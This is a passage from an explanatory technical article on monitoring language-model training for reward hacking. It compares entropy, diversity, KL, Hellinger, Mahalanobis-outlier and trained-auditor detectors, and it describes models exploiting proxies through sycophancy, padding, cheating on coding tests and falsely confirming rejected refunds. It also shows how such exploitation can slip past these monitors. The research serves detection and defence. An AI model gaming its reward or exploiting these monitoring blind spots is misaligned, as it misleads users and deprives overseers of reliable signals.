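| Distinct-1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | Rises |
| Self-BLEU, single words only | 0.73 | 0.13 | Rises |
| Embedding distance | 0.40 | 0.10 | Falls |
| Vendi score | 2.15 | 1.34 | Falls |

Length also affects distinct-n, because common words recur in longer texts. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) both correct for this by dividing by the number of different sequences that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. The correction is small for typical replies. Sixteen replies of 300 tokens contain 4,800 tokens, and random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give about 4,690 different tokens, so the corrected score is about 2% higher. Words recur far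 more in real text than in random draws, so it's still best to compare replies of similar length.

### One prompt or many

A developer can measure diversity, like distance, per prompt (among several replies to the same prompt) or across prompts (in a collection with one reply from each). For the entropy of whole replies, a simple equation connects the two:

entropy across prompts = average entropy per prompt + information a reply gives about its prompt.

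Suppose customers ask four kinds of question equally often, and the reference model always answers each kind with its own correct reply. Its per-prompt entropy is zero, and its across-prompt entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If the updated model gives every customer the same reply, thanking them for their patience, per-prompt entropy stays at zero but across-prompt entropy also falls to zero. A developer who measured only per-prompt entropy would miss the change.

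A fall in per-prompt diversity alone is easier to excuse, since the model may simply have settled on the right answer to each question.

### Why optimisation narrows outputs

A model that maximises a proxy score without any restraint gives all its probability to the highest-scoring reply, so its per-prompt entropy is zero. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal model is

π(y|x) proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

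Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05. At that setting, if one reply scores 0.5 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies its odds relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training may stop well short of that optimum, but it moves the model towards it.

At the optimum, replies with equal proxy scores keep their relative frequencies, so only the variety that the proxy penalises is lost. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. The optimal model would then still produce both, in their original ratio.

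Human raters could add to the narrowing if they prefer text that sounds familiar. Suppose the reward model scores quality but also adds a bonus of β · log π0(y|x), which favours typical replies. The optimal policy then has π0 squared as a factor. If the three parcel replies are equally good, their probabilities go from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats with no gain in quality. The size of this bonus in practice would depend on the raters.

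Training also has a feedback loop, which Verma (2026) describes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about small training runs. Reinforcing successful replies concentrates probability on them, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the fall in entropy to tokens with a positive advantage, roughly those in replies that scored better than expected. It also found that the speed of the fall depends on how varied the training data are, how far each update may move the model, and whether the updates reuse replies from older versions of the model.

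### Diversity at each stage of training

Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of feedback training on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. They compared a model trained only on example summaries (supervised fine-tuning) with the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and with best-of-16 sampling. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

Reinforcement learning made the summaries of a given post much less varied, both in wording and in embedding distance. A third measure, which used a classifier to detect contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. Diversity across posts also fell, but by much less. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, and its summaries were about as varied across posts as the supervised model's, or more so, which suggests that the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss. Quality improved,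 as GPT-4 preferred the reinforcement-learning summaries to human references more often than it preferred the supervised summaries to those references.

Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty lowered both quality and per-prompt diversity, even though it should have kept the model closer to the more varied supervised one. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because a strong enough penalty would leave the supervised model unchanged. But it means that a developer can't infer diversity from KL divergence. The results for instruction-following models were inconclusive, as the study found no meaningful differences. The researchers suspected that their measures suited short outputs better.

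By 2026, researchers could track output diversity through a whole training recipe. Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 published versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, drawing 16 replies per prompt. The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct versions answer directly. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

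| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The largest loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples and has no proxy score to over-optimise. Karouzos and colleagues link the severity of the loss in Think to its use of examples from only two teacher models. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model, drew on more sources, and restored some of the lost diversity. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

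A diversity alarm would therefore detect different things depending on the reference model. A company that compares against the base model will see diversity fall sharply during supervised training, whether or not any proxy later misleads the company. If it instead uses the preference-tuned Think model as the reference, there is little diversity left to lose, and ordinary reinforcement learning may even increase it.

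The choice of diversity measure also matters. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based tuning affect them differently. A developer who tracks only token entropy therefore can't assume that finished outputs are narrowing at the same rate.

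### Entropy and accuracy in reasoning models

Researchers who train models on automatically checked answers track entropy closely. According to a blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement. After that, entropy kept falling towards zero and performance levelled off.

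*No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to performance R and entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

When a is positive, performance rises whenever entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. The curve has no peak, unlike Gao and colleagues' curves for reward models. In these experiments the reward came from checking answers, so the proxy stayed close to true quality and a fall in entropy accompanied real learning. A developer therefore can't use the formula to detect when a worse proxy has begun to mislead the model.

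The ceiling does make entropy useful for judging how much a model can still improve. A model with little entropy left has little room to improve because it keeps trying the same solutions. *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, reports that Cui and colleagues' own methods of slowing the fall in entropy beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

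Verma describes a run that trained a model to answer questions by searching. Average token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the model stopped improving. The run did not crash, and its reward could still look healthy. The replies to each question had become so alike that they earned similar rewards, which left the algorithm with no better reply to reinforce. Low entropy here was a sign of stalled learning, which is different from a decline in quality.

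High entropy can also be a bad sign. When Verma added a bonus for uncertainty, a small bonus failed to stop entropy from falling and a large one led to incoherent text. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the same two dangers and reports that a common method for preventing entropy collapse did not prevent a later stall in performance. An alarm that responds only to falling entropy would miss such a stall.

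Low entropy may do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that more severe entropy collapse was correlated with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. The support company's model, for example, could give wrong delivery dates as confidently as correct ones. However, the correlation doesn't establish that low entropy caused the overconfidence.

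### Harmless falls and hidden declines

When a question has one correct answer, a model's answers become less varied as it improves. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo base model got 56% right on the first attempt and the final Think model got 93%. Much of the variety in the base model's answers came from wrong answers that the Think model no longer gave.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated this effect by measuring diversity again among correct replies only. On the HumanEval programming problems, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, 83% remained, which means the correct replies had become much more alike. A support company could do the same with its own replies, but would first have to establish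 which are correct.

Some narrowing is deliberate. The support company wants two customers with identical refund claims to get the same decision, and training that achieves this will lower per-prompt diversity. On questions of opinion or in fiction, the same fall could be a loss. The Think model lost 78% of its embedding diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, but the contradiction classifier still detected opposing claims among its replies. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine whether these were different points of view or just inconsistency.

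Wording can stay varied while content converges, as in the late-parcel example. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, the corrected distinct-n score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in distinct-n could reflect less repetition within each story, because the score pools the words of all 16 stories. The Think model's stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's, so the fall in embedding distance did not indicate worse writing, judged by these comparisons.

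Karouzos and colleagues found the reverse case, in which quality falls and diversity does not, when they suppressed the Think models' reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 18% while embedding diversity stayed the same. On news summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.09 to 0.22, while quality fell by 48%. They conclude that suppressing reasoning recovers no diversity on any task, but their figures for summaries contradict this. The decline in quality came from disrupting the model rather than over-optimising it, but a developer looking for a fall in diversity would still have missed it.

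Rare behaviour hardly affects averages over pairs of replies. In the Meta experiment, farewells became almost four times as common but remained rare. The chance that two randomly drawn replies both contain "bye" rose from 0.005% to 0.08%, so embedding distance across prompts would barely change.

Diversity also does not show whether a model has converged on the right answer, since a model that converged on a misconception could have the same diversity as one that converged on the truth. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer from the same model, because the models had converged on the misconception.

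### Does diversity fall before quality?

An early warning has to come before the decline, and diversity often falls early. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, an alarm set to go off when entropy halved would have done so within the first twelfth of training, with about a quarter or more of the improvement still to come. If a reward model later misled such a run, the alarm would have preceded the decline, but it would have gone off just as early in a run that never went wrong.

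Diversity is useful as a warning sign only if it behaves differently in runs that are about to decline, and none of these studies tests that. Kirk and colleagues compared finished models, and Karouzos and colleagues compared models from successive training stages. Cui and colleagues tracked entropy and performance together, but in the results summarised here performance rose and then levelled off. Verma's book describes a run that stalled, but its entropy chart interpolates between a few logged values, so the order of events is uncertain.

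A direct test would record the proxy score, true quality and several diversity measures at the same checkpoints, in runs that over-optimise and runs that do not. It would need enough test questions to locate the peak in quality. Verma at first chose between versions of a model using 36 questions, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points at 50% accuracy. With 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points. The best scores from the small test fell by 7 to 11 points on the larger one. An error of that size could easily move the apparent peak to a different checkpoint and reverse the order in which diversity and quality seem to fall.

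## Tests of distance statistics on models known to exploit their proxy

As with diversity measures, a distance statistic's value as a warning depends on how it behaves both in models that exploit their proxy and in comparable models that do not.

### Traffic and epidemic simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built such a test from simulated worlds in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Their models were policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A language model is also a policy, with tokens as its actions. They trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed proxies and measured the true reward separately. With five of the proxies, larger policies earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt.

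In one traffic simulation, the policy controls cars joining a motorway. The goal is a short average commute, but the proxy is average speed. Small policies let the cars merge, which slows the motorway traffic slightly. Larger policies stop the cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the motorway never slow down. Average speed rises, but so does the average commute, because the cars on the ramp are stuck. In the COVID simulation, the policy sets social-distancing rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. Larger policies impose restrictions before there are clear signs of infection.

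For each of five tasks, Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized policy with acceptable true reward as the reference, which they call the trusted policy. One author labelled the policies acceptable or problematic according to their true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. They then tested whether the statistics could separate the two groups without using the true reward.

The researchers ran each policy and, at regular steps, compared its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have had in the same situation. This resembles the token-by-token calculation of KL divergence. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which they define as

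½ · sum over actions a of (√π(a) − √π0(a))².

For continuous actions, such as acceleration, an integral replaces the sum. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no actions in common. The researchers then took either the mean distance over the run or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

They scored each statistic by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A statistic that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100%, and an uninformative one gets about 50%. The first task below has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which make 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence was higher for the problematic policy in 17 of these pairs, so its AUROC is 81.0%.

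| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Problematic / acceptable | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | Goals wrongly weighted | 7 / 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge | Speed measured only near the merge | 9 / 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge | Speed replaces commute time | 7 / 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck | Goals wrongly weighted | 9 / 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
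| COVID | Political cost left out | 6 / 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every statistic fell below 60% on at least one task. The 45.2% for COVID means that problematic policies tended to be slightly closer to the trusted policy than acceptable ones were. Both means were close to chance on the task where large policies learned to stop cars on the ramp, although anyone watching the simulation would notice this behaviour. The trusted policy there was a network with only four hidden units, so even acceptable policies may have differed from it at most steps.

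The choice of distance made little difference. The two distances are almost equal for small changes (0.074 and 0.076 in the earlier parcel example), and AUROC depends only on how a statistic orders the policies. The choice between mean and range mattered more. For COVID, switching from mean to range Hellinger raised the AUROC from 59.5% to 88.1%. A few sharp departures, such as an early lockdown, can produce a large range while barely changing a mean over 200 steps. But the range did worse than the mean on three of the other four tasks, and a developer could not have known in advance which to use.

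### How much 21 pairs can show

Pan and colleagues give no margins of error, but the numbers of policies allow a rough check. In the first task, each pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable policy accounts for almost 5 percentage points of the AUROC. If distance were unrelated to quality, all 120 possible placements of the 3 acceptable policies in the ranking of 10 would be equally likely. Eleven of them give an AUROC of at least 81%, so a useless statistic would do this well 9% of the time. The same probability is 3% for the 88.9% in the bottleneck task and 1% for the 88.1% in the COVID task. With 15 results in the table, one result at the 1% level is not very surprising.

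The five tasks together give 265 pairs. Mean Jensen-Shannon ordered 63% of them correctly, mean Hellinger 66% and range Hellinger 71%. An uninformative statistic would score between about 35% and 65% in 95% of such experiments. The distances therefore probably give some information about which policies are problematic, but far too little to decide whether to release a model.

The paper's other measure, the F-1 score, is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of problematic policies that trigger an alarm. For each statistic, the researchers report the best F-1 score that any threshold achieves. In the first task, this score is 0.824 for all three statistics. Flagging every policy would also score 0.824, because 7 of the 10 policies are problematic. Range Hellinger did no better than flagging every policy in two other tasks, where it scored 0.720 and 0.857.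 A developer would also have to choose a threshold without knowing which policies are problematic, and would usually do worse than the best threshold.

The test differs from monitoring an updated chatbot in two ways. First, the policies under test were trained separately from the trusted policy and had different network sizes, whereas an updated chatbot would be compared with its own earlier version. Harmless differences between training runs therefore add to the distances, and comparing a model with its predecessor might give less noisy results. But the problematic policies tended to be the larger ones, so their distance from the small trusted policy might partly reflect size, making the statistics seem better at detecting exploitation than they are. Second, the researchers compared policies of different sizes, not successive stages of one training run, so the test does not show whether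 a distance rises before true quality falls.

### KL divergence in an image generator

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a statistic through training in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, a text-to-image model, to score highly on four proxy reward models. CLIP and ICT assess how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict which images people prefer. On pairs of images that people had compared, CLIP scored the preferred image higher 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%.

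Human experts judged that the model began to exploit HPS at step 200. The typical signs of this are over-saturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes. The researchers checked whether the mean reward, its standard deviation or the KL divergence from a reference distribution would have revealed the exploitation. They generated 50 images for one prompt at each of five steps. The KL values, in nats if they used the natural logarithm, were as follows.

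| Reward model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Ba and colleagues conclude that none of the three statistics shows a reliable pattern. They acknowledge that KL rose sharply when exploitation began, but object that it rose for all four reward models at once and so did not identify which one was being exploited. A developer who only wants to know when to stop and look at the images could accept that limitation. The fall in KL at step 300 is a greater problem, because an alarm set at 10 would have gone off for HPS at step 200, stopped at step 300 while the model was still exploiting its reward, and resumed at step 400.

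That fall may come from a labelling error. Another table in the paper lists readings for three prompts at step 300. For the first prompt, the four KL values match those given above for step 400, apart from rounding, but the mean rewards closely match those for step 300. At least one set of KL values therefore probably has the wrong step number. If so, KL may have behaved less erratically than it appears.

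The paper also does not specify which distributions these KL values compare. It gives four different values for the same 50 images, one for each reward model, so the researchers probably compared distributions of reward scores, not the probabilities of the images themselves. Such a comparison loses information in the same way as a histogram of proxy scores.

With only 50 images, the size of the readings may also depend on how the researchers estimated the distributions. If they sorted 50 reference images into bins, every occupied bin would hold at least a fiftieth of them, and KL could not exceed log 50, or 3.9 nats, unless some new images fell into bins with no reference images. Readings of 5 to 20 would then depend on the small number that the program substitutes for zero. Fitting a smooth curve to the scores avoids empty bins, but large readings depend on the curve's shape far from any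 data.

The mean rewards are also hard to interpret, because the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, whereas a proxy score normally rises when a model exploits it. The evidence that the model exploited HPS therefore comes from what the experts saw in the images. HPS had the highest KL at step 100, before the experts saw any problem, but a single prompt is too little evidence to treat this as an early warning. The researchers also give no KL readings from a run without over-optimisation, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

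Ba and colleagues use GPT-4o rather than a statistic to inspect the images every 100 steps, giving it a description of how images degrade under each reward model. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. They did not score KL on the same samples, so the two methods cannot be compared directly. GPT-4o was also given descriptions of failures that the researchers had already collected, while measuring KL requires no such examples.

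### Outliers in a reward model's representations

A statistic may work better if it ignores changes that are irrelevant to human preferences. This is the idea behind the outlier test in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Its specially trained reward model compresses each reply into a short list of numbers, s, that retains what helps to predict people's preferences and discards as much as possible of the rest. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of these lists for the reference model's replies, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new reply is

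d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

which measures how far the reply is from the mean, relative to how much the reference replies vary in that direction.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, which vary independently among the reference replies with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A reply that is 0.5 from the mean on only the first number has a d² of 0.25, which is unremarkable. One that is 0.5 from the mean on only the second has a d² of 25. If the numbers are normally distributed, fewer than one reference reply in 200,000 would be that far away. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the mean is 0.5 for both replies.

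The test flags a reply if less than 1% of reference replies would be expected to lie at least as far from the mean. The share of flagged replies is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). The researchers tracked it while training four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. In the same experiments, the models' win rates against the reference model, as judged by GPT-4, fell in the later stages.

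GPT-4 also labelled individual replies as exploitative or normal, and those it labelled exploitative were generally much further from the reference mean. The main results are charts, with no AUROC or error rates, so they cannot be compared with the figures from the traffic simulations. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two kinds of reply. Outliers in a standard reward model's representations did not reliably indicate exploitation, so a company would have to train a special reward model to use this test.

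The results cover only the failures GPT-4 looked for when labelling replies, which were excessive caution, off-topic answers, and verbose or repetitive text. These all change a reply's manner or subject. The support company's worst failure, confirming a refund that the payment system rejected, was not among them and might look like an ordinary reply.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also only nominal. The researchers removed extreme reference replies before calculating μ and Σ, to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. This shrinks the estimated spread, so more than 1% of the reference model's own replies may count as outliers. A developer should measure the actual rate on reference replies not used in the calculation. Low MOP in some of the paper's other runs is weak evidence of good behaviour, because those runs penalised the Mahalanobis distance during training.

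Because the test flags only replies unlike the reference model's, reweighting can improve MOP while making the service worse. Suppose a tenth of the support assistant's replies were polite farewells with representations close to the mean. If the updated assistant answers every customer with one of these farewells, MOP falls from about 1% to zero. Reweighting raises MOP only when it favours replies that were already unusual. Even then, best-of-n can raise it only so far, because it makes a reply at most n times as likely. If 1% of the reference model's replies are outliers, best-of-16 cannot raise the share above 16%.

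Comparing the whole distribution of distances would be more sensitive. In the farewell example, the updated assistant's distances would all be small and the reference model's would be spread out, so a two-sample test would detect the difference. A company could run this test on the distances it already computes for MOP.

### A detector trained on exploits

Developers can also train a classifier on examples of exploitation. Comparing a distance statistic with such a classifier gives a sense of how much is lost by not using examples. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. The Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model, and the Auditor learns to use the reward model's internal representations to tell the Hacker's exploits from good replies.

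The Auditor was tested on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative replies, all with high proxy scores. The average proxy score was 0.91 for genuine replies and 0.89 for exploits, so the proxy was no help in telling them apart. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor separated the two groups most, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21.

The Auditor's AUROC averaged 82% across sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on coding tests. A separate table lists its error rates: it wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine replies and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. Error rates that low on the same replies would imply an average AUROC of at least 88%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different tests.

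The Auditor's accuracy depends on being trained on similar exploits. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length exploits could detect the other with an AUROC of 75% to 77%, but transfer to or from coding-test exploits gave only 55% to 62%, not far above chance. An Auditor trained on past exploits might therefore miss a new kind.

Beigi and colleagues also found that exploitation spread through a growing minority of replies while the rest changed less. The share of replies with a high proxy score and signs of exploitation reached 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for coding. Pooled squared MMD responds weakly to this kind of change, but methods that score each reply separately, such as the Auditor or the outlier test, let a developer examine those replies directly.

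The timing of the decline also varied. With sycophancy, the proxy and true performance rose together for much of training before they diverged. With length, true performance peaked early. With coding, it collapsed below the reference model's level once the model learned to cheat. Testing a warning statistic on only one of these failures would therefore be weak evidence of how early it warns of the others.

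The table compares the three tests of distance statistics with the trained Auditor.

| Study | Statistic | Ground truth | Harmless cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances between action probabilities | True reward, with labels by one author | 36 acceptable policies, against 38 problematic ones | AUROC from 45.2% to 88.9%; each statistic below 60% on some task |
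| Ba and colleagues | KL divergence, probably between reward scores | Human experts' view of the images | No healthy run | Sharp rise at step 200, when exploitation began, then an apparent fall |
| *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | Share of outliers by Mahalanobis distance | GPT-4's labels for known kinds of exploit | Replies that GPT-4 considered normal | Sharp rise later in training; exploits mostly far from the reference mean |
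| Beigi and colleagues | Trained classifier, not a distance | Genuine replies and the Hacker's exploits | 500 genuine replies | Average AUROC of 82%; 55% to 62% when transferring to or from coding |

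## Exploiting a proxy by reweighting outputs the reference model already produces

An outlier test flags replies that the reference model would hardly ever write. An updated model can raise its proxy score without writing any of these, by writing more of the high-scoring replies that the reference model already produces. Training with a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling both do this in theory, and some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly does it in practice.

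### Reweighting by proxy score

Written in full, the earlier formula for the model that maximises the training objective with a KL penalty of weight β is

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their training method on this formula, which was already known. To see why it holds, call this model π*. For any updated model π, the objective equals

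β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. It is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no model does better than π*.

The updated model in the earlier parcel example is the optimum for the following proxy scores if β is 0.1.

| Reply | π0 | Proxy score r | exp(r/β) | π0 × exp(r/β) | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the parcel | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Asks for the order number | 0.30 | 0.069 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
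| Apologises and says goodbye | 0.10 | 0.208 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Z is 2.0, the total of the fifth column. The farewell scores only 0.208 more than tracing the parcel, but this makes it four times as common.

The exponential is never zero or infinite, so π* can give every reply that the reference model could give, and no others. True quality does not appear in the formula. Rearranging it gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β · log Z(x),

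which means that the density ratio puts the replies to a prompt in the same order as the proxy does. A developer who sorts replies by density ratio therefore finds out what the proxy rewarded, and still has to read them to find out whether they are any good. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula describes the direction in which the penalised objective pushes a model rather than where the model ends up.

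### Best-of-n

Best-of-n reweights by rank instead of by score. Let u be the share of the reference model's replies that score lower than a given reply. The best of n replies has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density ratio at rank u is the slope of this function, n · uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the top reply becomes 16 times as common, and the median reply becomes about 2,000 times as rare. Averaging the log of this ratio over the chosen replies gives

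KL(π ‖ π0) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the formula for the reverse direction, n − 1 − log n.

| n | Highest density ratio | KL(π ‖ π0) | KL(π0 ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 94.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 |

The reverse direction grows so fast because best-of-n almost never returns low-scoring replies, which make up most of what the reference model writes.

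Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for KL(π ‖ π0), which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is exact only if no two replies tie and every individual reply has probability zero, which is impossible for a real model because it chooses from a finite number of replies. If δ is the probability of the most likely reply, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible when n²δ is far below 1, as it normally is for long replies.

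The formula's error can be large for short replies. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy prefers. Best-of-n can at most give the preferred output every time, so KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats. In the parcel example, with the same order of proxy scores, best-of-4 gives the three replies with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The true KL is 0.52 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The same problem arises with an automatic checker that only accepts or rejects, because all accepted replies tie. If the checker accepts half of the reference model's replies and the company picks at random among the accepted ones, KL again stays below 0.69 nats.

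The density ratio never exceeds n, because a reply can win only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times the reply's probability under the reference model.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n replies at random but favours those with high proxy scores. This still reweights the reference model's replies, but more mildly. It reduced over-optimisation in the paper's experiments, especially when the proxy was poor.

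### From one reply in 10,000 to one in 100

Suppose one in 10,000 of the support assistant's replies confirms a refund that the payment system rejected. Customers who get this message are pleased and click thumbs-up. After an update, one reply in 100 does this. If the company sends 100,000 replies a week, the number of customers misled each week rises from 10 to 1,000.

KL is lowest if all other replies keep their relative frequencies. It is then

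0.01 · log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9999) = 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats.

This is 0.00012 nats per token over 300-token replies, about an eighth of the divergence that Thinking Machines measured between two programs running the same model.

For the population stability index, suppose the company has thought of this failure and reserved a bin for it. PSI is then

0.0099 · log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.0099 · log(0.9999/0.99) = 0.046.

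This PSI is less than half the usual cut-off of 0.1. The rate would have to reach about 1.9%, or 190 times its original level, before PSI passed that cut-off.

| Rate after the update | False confirmations per 100,000 replies | Lowest possible KL | PSI with a reserved bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 1.9% | 1,900 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| 4.1% | 4,100 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
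| 10% | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

PSI is far lower if the false confirmations don't have their own bin. Suppose they share a bin with other replies, and that bin holds 10% of the reference model's output. If false confirmations then rise to one in 100 replies, PSI is about 0.0008.

PSI is low even when the sample is large enough to show the difference between the models. In 1,000 replies from each model, the company would expect about ten false confirmations from the updated model and most likely none from the reference model. If the true rates were equal, all ten would come from the updated model only about one time in 1,000. But with half a reply added to each bin to avoid an infinite result, PSI is only 0.03, which is too low to prompt action even though the counts would alarm anyone who looked at them.

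The 0.036 nats is also a minimum, and a real update changes much else. If false confirmations get the highest proxy scores, best-of-100 raises their rate to almost 1%. The total KL from best-of-100 is 3.62 nats, and the rise in false confirmations accounts for about 1% of it. The developer would see a substantial KL, but it would be almost the same if the assistant had never wrongly confirmed a refund.

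Testing the replies one at a time doesn't help either, because only the number of false confirmations has changed. A false confirmation is worded like a true one, so an outlier test based on the text will usually accept it. A test based on the reference model's probabilities has a similar weakness, because it can confuse a rare event with ordinary variation in length. A one-in-10,000 event adds 9.2 nats to a reply's negative log-probability. If ordinary text adds 0.2 nats per token, 46 extra tokens add the same amount.

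### Flattery, overconfidence, padding and persuasive errors

The text that language models learn from contains flattery, bluffing, padding and persuasive arguments for false conclusions. A reference model will therefore produce each of these at least occasionally, and a proxy can favour any of them. The rates in the table are invented, and the KL values assume that everything else stays in proportion.

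| Behaviour | Rate before | Rate after | KL | PSI with a reserved bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the customer | 5% | 12% | 0.038 | 0.067 |
| Admits doubt when unsure | 20% | 10% | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| Adds a paragraph that repeats the answer | 10% | 60% | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| Gives a wrong answer that sounds right | 2% | 6% | 0.027 | 0.046 |

Padding is the easiest to detect, because it tends to affect many replies and a simple program can count words. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues trace it to raters who take length as a sign of thoroughness. They cite work in which reward models that score each step of a solution gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. They also report that reasoning models can produce repetitive thoughts and useless rounds of self-correction, which look like careful thinking. A length histogram would show that these replies had become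 longer, but a developer might mistake the extra length for better reasoning.

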